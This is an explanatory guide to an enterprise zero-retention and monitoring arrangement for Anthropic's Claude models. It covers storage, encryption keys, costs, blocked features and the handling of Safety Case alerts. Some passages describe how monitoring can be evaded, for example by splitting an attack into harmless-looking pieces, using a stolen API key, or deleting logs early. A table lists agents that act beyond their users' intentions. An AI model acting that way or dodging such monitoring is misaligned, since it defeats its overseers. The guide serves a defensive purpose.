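All the published endorsements come from Anthropic's own announcement, and Help Net Security points out that the firms behind the design were a self-selected group of large buyers. The firms were also describing a system that had not yet been released, and often wrote in the future tense. Several, including Snowflake and the coding companies Cognition and Factory, sell products that use Claude, so they gain when their clients find Claude's terms acceptable. The endorsements are good evidence that EFS meets the contractual needs of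 large regulated firms, but in September the customers had nothing to report on whether it catches misuse.

### The interim exemption

EFS was not ready on 1 September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime. In November it extended this exemption to Fable 5.2. The exemption's terms mention only Fable, so Mythos users appear to have remained under the 30-day rule.

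The exemption covered a customer's "own internal business applications". A bank could let its analysts use Fable without retention, but it couldn't automatically offer the same terms in an app for the public. Anthropic could agree separate terms with the makers of certain products built on Claude, who could then pass the option on to their own eligible business customers. The Usage Policy and the real-time classifiers still applied, and Anthropic could change or withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse. AWS set an end date of 31 December 2026 for the exemption on Amazon's platforms.

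Because Anthropic had no stored conversations to compare for these customers, it gave up the monitoring it had used to justify the rule. It still had its classifiers' results, but these are little help against an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

The added risk may have been modest. Anthropic chose the customers, and a large bank is unlikely to run an espionage campaign. Restricting the exemption to internal use also kept strangers from reaching Fable through a customer's public product. But neither precaution helps much against stolen credentials. Someone who stole an exempt company's API key could have used Fable for weeks without leaving any conversations to search. It is unclear how many companies received the exemption or whether anyone misused their access.

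Anthropic may reasonably have judged that keeping its customers was worth a few months of this risk. The decision suggests that it considered data retention valuable but not essential for every user of a Covered Model, at least while Fable's other safeguards were in place.

### What the beta changed

The November beta made cross-request monitoring possible again for customers who move from the exemption to EFS. It added a third set of terms to the two that existed before:

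| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | What reads them automatically | Who reviews flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy ZDR | Nowhere after the answer, apart from flagged or legally required data | Anthropic's classifiers, one request at a time | Anthropic, if it keeps a flagged session |
| 30-day rule | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud on the services they manage | Automated systems, across requests | Anthropic's approved reviewers; Amazon's staff on Bedrock |
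| EFS ZDR | In the customer's own cloud storage | Automated systems, across requests | The customer's own staff |

The beta left the 30-day rule in place. In its December documentation, Anthropic still requires 30-day retention for all six Covered Models and rules out Legacy ZDR for them unless it expressly authorizes an exception. A company with no exemption that is ineligible for EFS, or has not set it up, has the same choice as in June. It can accept retention or use a model outside the category, such as Opus 5.5.

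Companies with the interim exemption will also have to decide soon. Once the exemption ends, AWS will retain all of their Fable traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection. AWS planned to let EFS customers keep that data in their own storage, under their own keys.

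## Where do prompts and responses go, and who can read them?

Suppose the law firm with the draft merger agreement adopts EFS. It reaches Claude Fable 5.2 directly through Anthropic's API, keeps its data in Amazon's cloud and encrypts that data with its own key. Automated systems will read the agreement at least twice, first to answer the firm's question and later to search the firm's recent conversations for signs of misuse.

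### The path of one request

The firm's software sends the agreement to Anthropic, and Claude replies. The firm's key isn't used yet. Claude has to read the agreement to find unusual clauses, so Anthropic's servers must hold a readable copy while it works. The real-time classifiers also check the request at this stage, as they did under Legacy ZDR.

A firm that wants to ask 20 questions about the agreement can use prompt caching so that Claude doesn't have to process the whole document each time. Anthropic then keeps the numbers the model computed from the text in memory a little longer, along with some cryptographic hashes, and deletes them promptly after the cache expires. It doesn't count this as storing the prompt.

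The prompt and response then go to the firm's own storage as Sealed Safety Data, Anthropic's name for the material that EFS monitors. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic's article on the beta, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Anthropic must therefore hold a copy until the transfer is complete, perhaps only for moments. The firm should ask what happens if its storage is offline. Anthropic could delete the conversation, which would leave a gap in the monitoring, or keep it until the storage recovers.

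Once the data arrives, the firm decides which employees may open the files, logs who does, and holds the encryption key. It is less certain how long the firm must keep the data. Reuters' source expected 30 days. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. Both can be true if 30 days is a minimum.

Automated systems read a "rolling window" of this data, so the oldest conversations drop out of the analysis as new ones come in. For Claude API customers, Anthropic runs these systems, which need permission to read the customer's storage and use its key. The text probably leaves the storage for analysis, since Anthropic told customers in September that their cloud provider would bill them for reads and for "data egress", the transfer of data out of the provider's service.

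On the provider's side, only automated systems may read the conversations. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review them, and that neither company uses them to train models or classifiers. The promise about classifiers keeps Anthropic from training its filters on real attacks on customers, which would be useful examples.

If the systems find something suspicious, they write an alert called a Safety Case, which the firm can collect from its own storage or through an API. The alert contains no prompts or responses, so an employee who receives it has to open the firm's storage to read what happened.

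If Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results under EFS, as it does under other zero-retention arrangements, it will know that a request from the firm looked suspicious on a certain day, even after the text is gone.

### Text that takes another route

As under Legacy ZDR, some features send text outside the arrangement. Anthropic blocks only a few of them under EFS, such as batch processing. Web search is an easy one to miss. Newer versions of Claude's search tool run code to filter the results, and Anthropic can keep, for up to 30 days, data from the environment where that code runs. A developer can avoid this by turning off the filtering. If the filtering stays on and a lawyer asks Claude to compare the merger agreement with recent news, Anthropic may keep some of the material.

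Outside companies can also receive information. When Claude fetches a web page for the firm, the site's publisher may record the address and details of the request. When Claude connects to other software, that software's operator handles the data under its own practices. EFS doesn't govern any of these records.

### Storage, keys and human review are separate choices

In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as options a customer could turn on separately. The law firm uses all three. Another company might object only to outsiders reading its conversations and not want to run its own storage.

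Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* explains how a customer creates a customer-managed encryption key (CMEK) in Amazon's key management service. The customer writes a policy that lets Anthropic's system encrypt and decrypt with the key, as long as each request includes the customer's organization ID. The customer keeps full administrative control of the key and can limit it to certain workspaces. The instructions warn customers to copy the identifier of Anthropic's system only from the published page and never from an email or chat message, presumably because a fraudster could send an identifier that grants access to someone else.

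A customer-managed key therefore doesn't hide the text from Anthropic's systems unless the customer withdraws it.

Anthropic's documentation implies that the beta supports these combinations for Covered Models:

| Who stores the conversations | Human review by the provider | Customer's own key | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for 30 days | Possible, for example after a flag | Optional for eligible customers | Yes, as the standard arrangement |
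| Anthropic, for 30 days | Off | Probably optional | Apparently |
| The customer | Off | Optional | Yes, as EFS ZDR |
| The customer | Possible | | Apparently not |

The second row is inferred from Anthropic's retention documentation, which says that certain features stop working "under EFS ZDR or with Anthropic Human Review off". The second condition would be redundant if a customer could turn off human review only by moving to EFS ZDR. A hospital that wants to keep outsiders from reading patient notes could therefore turn off human review and still leave the storage to Anthropic. But it would need its own logs to investigate an alert, unless Anthropic gave it a way to read the retained conversations.

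The documentation for the third row also seems inconsistent. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that a Claude Platform workspace with a key "must retain data", and *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* adds that an administrator can't turn retention off there. Yet the retention documentation describes customers who have both EFS ZDR and their own key. These rules are compatible if storage by the customer counts as retention. Any company that wants both should confirm this before it attaches a key, because it can't remove or replace the key afterwards.

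### Who runs the monitoring on each cloud

Help Net Security quotes Munish Kumar Sharma of Wells Fargo summarizing the arrangement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". His description applies to the services where Anthropic is the data processor, but not to Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Claude.

| Service | Who runs the monitoring | Where the conversations go |
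|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | The customer's account with Amazon or Google |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | The customer's cloud account, presumably with Amazon |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | The customer's cloud account, presumably with Google |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | The customer's Amazon account; nothing leaves Amazon's environment |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | The customer's Google account; nothing leaves Google's environment |
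| Microsoft Foundry | Not yet available; probably Anthropic | Planned for the customer's Microsoft account |

For a bank that already keeps its records with Amazon, Bedrock adds the fewest new readers, because Anthropic receives none of the text. Claude Platform on AWS doesn't have this advantage. Amazon's staff may review flagged Bedrock traffic under the 30-day rule, but not under EFS.

The disadvantage is that the bank depends on one company for nearly everything. Amazon runs the model service, the monitoring, the storage and, in the usual setup, the service that holds the bank's key. If Amazon's monitoring system copied text it shouldn't, the bank would rely on Amazon's own logs to find out. A Claude API customer that stores its data with Amazon deals with two companies, but Amazon's storage logs give it a record of Anthropic's reads that Anthropic doesn't control.

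Microsoft Foundry customers have the same choices as before until EFS is available to them. In September, Anthropic named Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's storage service, as a future place to store their data.

### Can Anthropic keep flagged conversations for two years?

Anthropic's statements conflict on whether it keeps a copy of flagged sessions. Under its retention documentation, the two-year exception for flagged sessions applies "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place". It lists EFS ZDR among the available arrangements and doesn't exempt it. But according to Pogorelec's account of the beta, Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer.

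Whether Anthropic keeps a copy may depend on when the flag occurs. The real-time classifiers check a request while Anthropic still has the text. If they flag it, Anthropic could send one copy to the customer and keep another. The promise about copies would then apply only to conversations that aren't flagged. Alternatively, Anthropic may have written the two-year exception for Legacy ZDR and never meant it to cover EFS.

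A flag from the cross-request monitoring would come later, perhaps weeks after the conversation. By then the only full copy should be in the customer's storage, and Anthropic would have to copy the text back to keep it. That would be much harder to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in September that these flags go to the customer, whose own staff then take over.

Unless its contract says otherwise, a company should assume that the exception applies to conversations that the real-time classifiers flag. The law firm faces little risk, because a merger agreement is unlikely to trigger a classifier for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The risk is higher for a drug company that studies toxins or a security company whose staff write code to test for vulnerabilities. Their most sensitive work is also the most likely to be flagged by mistake, and Anthropic could then keep it for two years.

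The customer's key doesn't fully prevent this either. Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, the documentation for a log of staff access to customer data, says that Anthropic keeps some content beyond the normal period in rare cases, such as when an ongoing investigation needs severely harmful content. Anthropic then re-encrypts the content under a key other than the customer's, so that the investigation doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation. An automated system can start this process without anyone having read the text. The documentation doesn't exempt EFS customers, though Anthropic could only preserve content it already had a copy of.

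### Withdrawing the key or deleting the data

A customer can cut off Anthropic's access by disabling its key. Within about an hour, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data the key protects. The delay probably exists because Anthropic's systems cache keys briefly instead of requesting them for every operation. Enabling the key again restores access, but if the customer deletes the key, Anthropic cannot recover the data. The key protects only data that Anthropic's systems write after it takes effect, so the law firm should attach it before uploading anything sensitive.

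Withdrawing the key also stops the monitoring, because the systems can't compare conversations they can't decrypt. The firm's own security team would lose access to anything encrypted with the same key. A firm that left its key disabled would probably lose access to Fable, because retention is a condition of using Covered Models. On the Claude API, Anthropic already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organizations whose retention settings don't meet that condition. Firms would do well to find out before an emergency whether a disabled key leads to the same rejection, and how quickly.

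Early deletion is harder to prevent, since the customer owns the storage. An employee who was using Fable to plan a break-in and had administrator rights over the storage could delete each day's conversations before the monitoring had enough data to detect a pattern. Cloud providers offer settings that stop anyone from deleting files for a fixed period. A careful security team would use them and give control of the storage to people who don't use Claude for their daily work.

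An honest company might delete data early, for example because a client demands it, but it would lose some protection. If the monitoring needs three weeks of history to recognize a stolen API key and the company keeps only one, the thief may go unnoticed. Any Safety Cases written before the deletion could remain, but without the conversations they refer to, a suspicion would be hard to confirm or dismiss.

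### What a court could order

Under EFS, a court can order the firm to hand over its stored conversations. The firm has the key, so it can't claim to be unable to read them. In the US, a company generally has to stop deleting relevant records once it expects to be sued, so a firm that planned to delete everything after 30 days might have to keep some conversations for years.

The authorities could also approach the cloud provider. Amazon stores the encrypted files and, if the firm uses Amazon's key service, also runs the service that can decrypt them. How far a court could make Amazon decrypt them against the firm's wishes depends on the law, not the encryption. When Anthropic encrypts customer data itself, it supports keys held with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If EFS allows the same choice for the customer's storage, the firm could keep its files with one company and its key with another,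 so an order to either company would yield less.

If Anthropic were ordered to hand over data, it would have much less to provide than under the 30-day rule. It could still have to hand over conversations awaiting transfer, flagged sessions it had kept, and records such as classifier results.

Anthropic's permission to read the firm's storage raises a harder problem. A court can demand documents that a company controls, even if someone else stores them. A litigant could argue that Anthropic controls the conversations because its systems can open them at any time. Anthropic would answer that it may open them only for automated monitoring and that the firm can end the permission. That answer seems stronger, provided the contract limits the permission in those terms, and a firm with secrets to protect has reason to make sure it does.

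### Is this zero data retention?

MindStudio, an AI software company, objects to the label. In a company blog post, it calls the arrangement "closer to zero data custody", with Anthropic keeping "a standing read permission". That description is accurate for the Claude API, but on Bedrock, Amazon has the permission instead.

Anthropic keeps no copy of customers' prompts and responses under either legacy ZDR or EFS ZDR. Under legacy ZDR, its systems also could no longer read the text once they had answered, whereas EFS ZDR lets automated systems read it throughout the monitoring window. If Claude takes a minute to answer and the window is 30 days, those systems can read the merger agreement for about 43,000 times as long as before.

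This matters most if someone breaks into the monitoring system. Under the 30-day rule, an intruder at Anthropic might find many customers' conversations together in Anthropic's storage. With EFS, the intruder would have to fetch them from each customer's account. Those reads could show up in the customer's logs, and the customer could disable the key. Under Legacy ZDR, there would be almost nothing to fetch. EFS is therefore safer than the 30-day rule against this kind of theft, but less safe than Legacy ZDR.

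EFS also creates a risk independent of Anthropic, because each customer must now protect a collection of its most revealing conversations with Claude. A large bank probably does this well, but a smaller company could expose the whole collection with one mistake in its storage settings.

Some endorsements in Anthropic's announcement overstate what the design does. Cognition, the coding company, wrote that "customer data and identities never leave our side". On the Claude API, the data has to reach Anthropic for Claude to answer, and Anthropic's systems read it again for monitoring. Anthropic itself makes the more careful claim that customers store the data in infrastructure they control.

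"Zero data retention" is a fair name if it means that the provider keeps no copy of ordinary conversations, but it can mislead because a copy still exists and the provider's systems can read the text after answering. The two-year exception also makes it uncertain whether the provider keeps copies of flagged conversations.

### What a customer can check

The law firm can test some of these promises itself. Claude's API gives every response a message ID. If the firm records these IDs, it should be able to check them against the conversations in its storage and notice if any are missing. The firm can also see in its storage logs when the monitoring system opened a file, but not what the system did with the text afterwards.

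The customer's audit logs also record every operation with the key, according to Anthropic's help article on customer-managed keys. But Anthropic's systems cache keys, so a person could read something without causing a separate entry, according to its Access Transparency documentation. The key log is therefore good evidence of when Anthropic's systems were active, but it can't be relied on to show how much they read.

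Access Transparency is the main check on human readers. It logs each time someone at Anthropic views a customer's prompts or responses, recording the time, the reason, the message ID and the person's department, but not their name. For customers who get their keys through EFS on the Claude Platform, Anthropic turns it on when they attach their first key. Since nobody at Anthropic is supposed to read conversations under EFS, the log should be empty. Even one entry would be a reason for the firm to call Anthropic, although entries can take up to two business days to appear.

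The firm can also check that Anthropic hasn't altered the list later. In a beta feature, Anthropic numbers each event and adds it to a signed log that only grows. The firm can verify mathematically that an event is in the log and that newer versions of the log still contain the older entries. If it received events 40 and 42 but never 41, it would know one was missing.

This protects only events that Anthropic recorded. If an employee found a way to read conversations without using the tools that create entries, the log would still be valid but incomplete. The log also doesn't cover automated reading, the only kind that EFS is meant to allow.

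The firm can't check some of Anthropic's promises itself. It can't look inside Anthropic's servers to confirm that Anthropic deleted its copy after the transfer, or that nobody trained a classifier on the firm's conversations. It has to rely on its contract and on whatever independent auditors are allowed to examine. The contract gives the firm a remedy if Anthropic breaks a promise, but the firm can use it only if it finds out about the breach.

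Access Transparency doesn't cover Bedrock, the Google-managed version or Foundry. A bank on Bedrock has to use Amazon's controls and ask Amazon for equivalent assurances, since Amazon runs the systems that read the bank's conversations.

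## What must a company set up, pay for and give up?

The law firm should set up and test EFS before it sends a confidential document, because some of the settings are permanent.

### Setting it up

Anthropic first has to approve the firm. To apply, the firm fills in a request form or contacts its account team. Pogorelec reports that eligible organizations receive instructions on how to start. The steps below are for a firm that wants its own storage, its own key and no human review by Anthropic, and they are listed in order of dependency.

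1. Choose a workspace. EFS can apply to a single workspace, so the firm can try it with one team while the others keep Legacy ZDR. A new workspace is the safest choice, since the default one may have to follow the organization's setting, as it does for 30-day retention. The firm's software then needs API keys from the new workspace.

2. Create the storage. The beta supports Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage, depending on how the firm reaches Claude. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that companies must keep prompts and responses for 30 days. If the firm sets its storage to delete files automatically, it should therefore allow at least that long.

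3. Set the access permissions. Anthropic's systems need permission to write to the storage and read from it. The firm also decides which of its employees may open the files, and turns on logging.

4. Attach the encryption key. The firm asks Anthropic to turn on customer-managed keys, and someone with the Organization Admin role in Claude does the rest. Whoever creates the key in Amazon's cloud also needs the firm's Anthropic organization ID, without the "org_" at the start. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS* has the same requirements for a key held with Google.

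5. Check the Anthropic Human Review setting. Anthropic made fully automated review something that customers opt into, so the firm shouldn't assume that human review is off.

6. Wait. EFS ZDR applies only once the setup takes effect. If the workspace previously had 30-day retention, Anthropic would presumably go on storing its conversations until then.

7. Test with invented text. The firm should send a harmless prompt to Fable and then find the prompt and the response in its own storage.

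The last step matters because Fable also answers in a workspace with ordinary 30-day retention, where the conversation goes to Anthropic. Only the file in the firm's storage shows that the new arrangement is working.

The key needs the most care because the firm can't remove or replace it later. A firm could run its first trial in a workspace without a key and create a second workspace for confidential work. The key also turns on the Access Transparency log. Anthropic doesn't let organizations with that log call its API directly from a browser, so the firm's browser applications have to send their requests through its own servers.

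Developers can also bypass a correct setup by accident. A Claude Code session isn't covered by Claude Enterprise's zero-retention offering if the developer signs in with a personal account or uses another organization's API key. Administrators can use Anthropic's settings to restrict which organization developers log in to. The same mistake is possible under EFS, since Claude Code follows the terms of whichever workspace it uses.

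### When a request fails

If the retention settings don't qualify, the Claude API rejects a request to Fable 5 with a 400 "invalid_request_error" and a message that "your organization or workspace must have data retention enabled". Anthropic documents this response for Fable 5, and the later Covered Models presumably behave the same way.

A 400 error means the request is invalid, so automatically resending it will fail. The code alone doesn't identify a retention problem, because Fable 5.2 also returns a 400 error if software edits an earlier part of a conversation and then sends back the model's later reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Developers should therefore log the full error message.

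The wording of the message could lead an administrator to open the Console and turn on "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". Fable would then work, but Anthropic would store the conversations, which a firm on EFS wants to avoid. The Console first asks the administrator to accept the retention terms, which gives a careful one a chance to stop.

Software can switch to Opus 5.5 when Fable is unavailable. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the API drops Fable's earlier reasoning but still returns a response.

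In Claude Code, developers whose organization can't use Fable either don't see it in the list of models or see it disabled. Anthropic's server rejects requests for it even if someone changes the settings on their own computer. Most developers won't notice, because Fable isn't the default.

### What stops working

Anthropic blocks some features under EFS, mostly because they require it to store text.

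| Feature | Under EFS ZDR | Why | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | The API refuses new batches | Anthropic has to store the jobs, with a retention period of 29 days | Send requests individually |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic's service doesn't run sessions | Anthropic stores the transcripts until the customer deletes them | Run agents in the company's own software |
| Structured outputs | Off for Covered Models if the customer uses its own key | Probably because Anthropic caches the required format outside the key's protection | Describe the format in the prompt and check the answer |
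| Message threads | The API rejects some requests | Anthropic holds the conversation in memory between requests | Send the full conversation each time |

Batch processing suits work that can wait, such as summarizing a year of old claims letters overnight. Companies that had only Legacy ZDR may not miss it, since Legacy ZDR never covered batches either. But a company that moves from 30-day retention to EFS might have to rewrite its overnight jobs.

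Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs an agent and keeps track of its work. In November Anthropic introduced a version that customers host themselves, including the session history. That version is eligible for Legacy ZDR as an exception, but not for EFS ZDR. A company can still build its own agent on the Messages API, which handles single requests, but it then has to write and maintain the software that runs the agent.

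Structured outputs make Claude's answer fit a format the developer specifies. The insurer might require a claim number, a date and an amount, so its database can accept every answer. Without this feature, the insurer's software has to check each answer and resend the request if a field is missing.

Losing structured outputs is a bigger problem on Fable because the usual substitute doesn't work there either. Developers often get a predictable format by forcing a model to call a "tool", a function with named fields, but Fable 5.1 rejects forced tool calls. Opus 5.5 has the same restriction, and for that model Anthropic recommends strict tool use, which checks the fields of any call the model makes. However, strict tool use relies on the same system as structured outputs, so a customer-managed key probably turns it off too. A company that depends on exact formats should test this before it attaches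 a key.

### Features that work but aren't covered

Other features keep working under EFS even though it doesn't cover them, so a successful request may still leave data with Anthropic.

Suppose a lawyer gives Claude a spreadsheet of a client's debts and asks for a chart. If the firm's software has code execution turned on, Claude may write a short program and run it on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic may keep data from that environment, as it can with filtered web searches, but the lawyer gets no warning of this. The conversation may still arrive in the firm's storage as usual, so the test with invented text wouldn't reveal the problem.

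The arrangement also doesn't cover uploaded files, Agent Skills (reusable packages of instructions that a company uploads for Claude) or the MCP connector, which lets Claude use outside software through a common protocol. Uploaded files without an expiry date can stay with Anthropic indefinitely.

Most of these have a covered alternative. The firm can include a PDF in the message instead of uploading it as a stored file. Large documents have fit more easily since October, when Anthropic raised the maximum request size on its own API from 32 to 128 megabytes. For charts and calculations, Claude can write commands that the firm's own computers run. Claude's memory tool is also covered, because the firm stores the notes itself.

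Anthropic is stricter with organizations that use its HIPAA arrangement for patient data. The API returns an error when they try to use most features the arrangement doesn't cover, and the error names the feature. A similar option for EFS would prevent many mistakes, and its absence is a weakness in a product for companies with strict data rules.

Companies can set up some of this protection themselves. A company that routes all its Claude requests through one internal server can set that server to reject any request that includes code execution or a stored file. Administrators can use the Console to turn off web fetch, which retrieves web pages, for the whole organization. AWS publishes an example policy for restricting features in Claude Platform on AWS workspaces where zero retention matters. Anthropic's list of what EFS covers applies only to its direct API, so customers on other platforms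 have to check those platforms' rules.

### What it costs

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and doesn't change its API prices or rate limits. The cloud provider bills the customer for storage, writes, reads and data transfer.

For an estimate, take a company that sends 10 million requests a month and stores 40 kilobytes for each, prompt and response together. That makes 400 gigabytes a month. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

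- Storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte per month, writes cost $0.005 per 1,000, reads cost $0.0004 per 1,000, and transfer out costs $0.09 per gigabyte. These are Amazon's long-standing list prices for S3 in Northern Virginia, without discounts or free allowances, and a company should check them against the current price list.
- Each request creates one file, which the company deletes after 30 days.
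- The monitoring reads each file once, and Amazon charges for transferring it out.

Agents produce much more data because their software sends the whole conversation again with every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 20 kilobytes, the finished conversation is 2 megabytes. But if every stored file contains the conversation so far, the files total 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) kilobytes, or 101 megabytes. With 100,000 such conversations a month, the company still sends 10 million requests, but it stores 10,100 gigabytes.

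| Monthly cost | Ordinary requests (400 GB) | Long agent conversations (10,100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $9 | $232 |
| Writes | $50 | $50 |
| Reads | $4 | $4 |
| Data transfer | $36 | $909 |
| Total | $99 | $1,195 |

If EFS stores only the new text from each step, the agents' 10,100 gigabytes shrink to 200 and the bill falls to about $77.

The largest uncertainty is how often the monitoring reads the same conversation. EFS analyzes a rolling window, and a simple design could reread the entire window every day. With a 30-day window, it would transfer each file out of storage 30 times. The monthly bill would rise to about $1,260 for the ordinary requests and $28,000 for the agents, before volume discounts. A better design would read each conversation once and keep some intermediate results.

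Data transfer may also be free for a Bedrock customer, because Amazon generally doesn't charge for moving data from S3 to its other services in the same region. But a customer-managed key adds a charge for each use. At Amazon's usual $0.03 per 10,000 operations, encrypting and decrypting 10 million files separately would cost $60, although caching the key reduces this.

These sums are tiny compared with the price of using the model. Anthropic bills by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If an ordinary request has 9,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, it costs about 11 cents. Ten million such requests cost $1.12 million, and the $99 cloud bill is less than 0.01% of that.

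Prompt caching greatly lowers the model's price for the agents, but even if cached text costs a tenth of the normal rate, the company would pay Anthropic more than $2 million a month. The cloud bill would be around 0.06% of that, or a little over 1% if the monitoring reads the whole window every day.

Losing batch processing can cost a company far more than storage does. Anthropic has traditionally charged half price for batched requests. If that discount still applies and a tenth of the company's ordinary requests could have been batched, sending them individually would add about $56,000 a month to its bill.

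Staff time will also cost most companies more than storage. Engineers have to set up the storage, rewrite software that uses blocked features, and look for features that aren't covered. Help Net Security points out that the customer also needs staff to review the alerts. Even a part-time analyst would cost more than the cloud bill in either column of the table.

### EFS or 30-day retention?

A company with Legacy ZDR can instead turn on 30-day retention in a single workspace. With this option, it has no storage to run and no cloud bill to pay. Batch processing and Anthropic's managed agents also work in that workspace, as long as Anthropic Human Review stays on.

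This is the better choice for work that isn't confidential. The law firm could use it to summarize thousands of published court judgments overnight, since the firm loses little if Anthropic stores them. It also suits a small company with no security staff to read the alerts from EFS, because Anthropic's reviewers are probably more useful to such a company.

The disadvantages of 30-day retention led customers to ask for EFS. For example, a firm can't use 30-day retention for clients whose contracts forbid Anthropic to hold the clients' documents.

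A company can keep 30-day retention and turn off human review, but Anthropic still holds the data, and the company loses batches and managed agents just as it would under EFS.

Large firms can use different arrangements for different work. The law firm could put client documents in an EFS workspace and public material, such as court judgments, in a workspace with 30-day retention, and leave its remaining work on Opus 5.5 under Legacy ZDR. The risk is that an employee uses the wrong workspace. If someone pasted the merger agreement into the workspace for public material, the API would accept the request and Anthropic would keep the document for 30 days. Separate API keys and clear workspace names help, and the firm can reduce the risk further by giving each team access only to the workspaces it needs.

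## What does an alert tell a security team, and what can the team do with it?

EFS creates an alert record called a Safety Case, which notifies a security team that the monitoring has found a suspicious pattern in the company's use of Claude. The team then has to find the conversations in its own storage and work out what happened.

The alert doesn't appear to stop anything by itself. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there", and EFS doesn't change how the model behaves. Someone with a stolen API key can presumably keep using it until the customer acts, unless the real-time classifiers block the requests.

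### What the record contains

Public descriptions of the Safety Case are thin. As Pogorelec describes it, customers fetch it from storage or through an API, and it contains no conversation text. Neither that account nor Anthropic's announcement and retention documentation gives these details:

- the fields in the record
- any categories or severity levels
- how soon the record arrives after the suspicious activity
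- how it identifies the conversations concerned
- whether a customer can mark an alert as false, or silence one with a known harmless cause

A customer should look for them in Anthropic's separate EFS documentation and ask its account team about anything missing.

Details like these let a security team decide in advance which alerts justify waking someone at night. For example, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* documents a rule for Amazon's Guardrails, which are filters that Bedrock customers configure themselves. The rule runs every ten minutes and searches the past hour. Its alerts have medium severity and a risk score of 47, and the documentation includes a guide to investigating them.

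The delay before an alert is especially hard to guess for EFS. AWS calls the monitoring it planned for Bedrock "automated offline abuse detection", which suggests that it runs after the model has answered. A monitor that compares requests also needs enough of them to form a pattern. An alert could therefore take minutes or days.

A firm should ask Anthropic for a sample Safety Case to test its procedures, because it can't easily trigger a real one without violating Anthropic's Usage Policy.

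### What the monitoring looks for

Anthropic mentions offensive work in cybersecurity or biology, and compromised customer credentials. Pogorelec also mentions agents that act beyond their users' intentions. The patterns and explanations in this table are illustrative.

| What EFS looks for | Possible pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber work | Requests over several days that together produce a break-in tool | Security staff are testing the company's own systems |
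| Offensive biological work | Questions from several accounts about making a pathogen more dangerous | A vaccine laboratory is studying that pathogen |
| Stolen or leaked credentials | A key used for claims letters suddenly writes code at night | A developer borrowed the key for a test |
| Agents that exceed their users' intentions | An agent enters a database that its task didn't mention | The agent had permission, but the permission wasn't in the conversation |

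This list may be incomplete, because Anthropic introduces its examples with "including". But a company shouldn't assume that EFS covers every kind of abuse. Anthropic mentions fraud among the misuse it has seen, but not among the things EFS looks for.

EFS is also not described as a way to stop employees from sharing confidential data with Claude. A bank employee who pastes a list of customers into a prompt may break the bank's rules without doing anything that resembles an attack. Companies usually use data-loss-prevention software to stop this kind of sharing, and several vendors have connected theirs to Claude Enterprise.

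### Getting alerts into the SIEM

If the alerts arrive as files in Amazon S3, the SIEM needs to detect new ones. A guide from Splunk, which makes SIEM software, explains a common method for doing this with a different kind of file, Bedrock's logs of model requests. S3 puts a message in a queue whenever a new file arrives, and Splunk's software checks the queue instead of searching all the stored files.

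The same method should work for Safety Cases, but the company has to limit it to the alerts. If the queue also receives a notice for every new conversation, the SIEM may copy the conversations too. Anyone who can search the SIEM could then read the law firm's merger agreement, even though the firm had restricted access to the original file. Fetching alerts through the API avoids this risk because the SIEM needs no permission to read the storage.

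The SIEM also needs other records about Claude, which a company can get through Anthropic's Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, Claude Platform customers can use it to collect events such as new API keys and changes to workspaces and membership. CrowdStrike, Datadog, Microsoft and many other companies offer ready-made connections. Anthropic's description of this data doesn't mention Safety Cases, so a company that already has such a connection may not receive EFS alerts through it.

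A Safety Case can be sensitive even without conversation text. An entry that links a named scientist to suspected biological misuse could damage that person's reputation if the whole IT department can see it. Companies should also restrict who can view these alerts in the SIEM.

### From the alert to the conversation

The investigator first has to find the right files. A Safety Case could easily list the message IDs of the suspicious responses. If it gives only a time and a workspace, the investigator will have to search through everything from that period.

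The team then has to identify the person who made the request. A company may route thousands of employees' requests through one internal server with one API key, so even a precise alert might lead only to that server. The company can solve this by having the server record which employee or program made each request, along with the message ID of the response. It has to start recording before anything goes wrong, because it can't reconstruct the link later.

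The analyst who receives the alert doesn't need permission to read the conversations. They can check the time, the key and the other logs, and pass the case to someone with clearance only if it still looks suspicious. That person should look at the whole pattern, since a single file may contain only one harmless-looking message.

Investigators should also copy the relevant files to a restricted place right away. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and receives an alert about the past three weeks of activity, the oldest conversation will be deleted in nine days, perhaps before anyone has finished reading.

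If a Bedrock customer lets Amazon route requests between regions, AWS stores the retained text in the region that processed each request, so the customer may have to look in more than one region. AWS described this for storage that Amazon manages, so customers who use their own storage should check where their files go.

The three investigations that follow are illustrations, not real incidents.

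### Investigation 1: a stolen API key

The insurer receives a Safety Case about possible credential theft. The key involved belongs to the software that summarizes claims letters, and the suspicious activity took place at 3 a.m.

The insurer should disable the key first and investigate afterwards, because claims letters can wait an hour and a thief can do more damage in the insurer's name while the key still works. A hospital that uses Claude to sort urgent messages would have a harder choice, and might create a replacement key and switch its software over before disabling the old one. Both should find out how the key leaked. If it was in a public code repository, a replacement put there could be stolen too.

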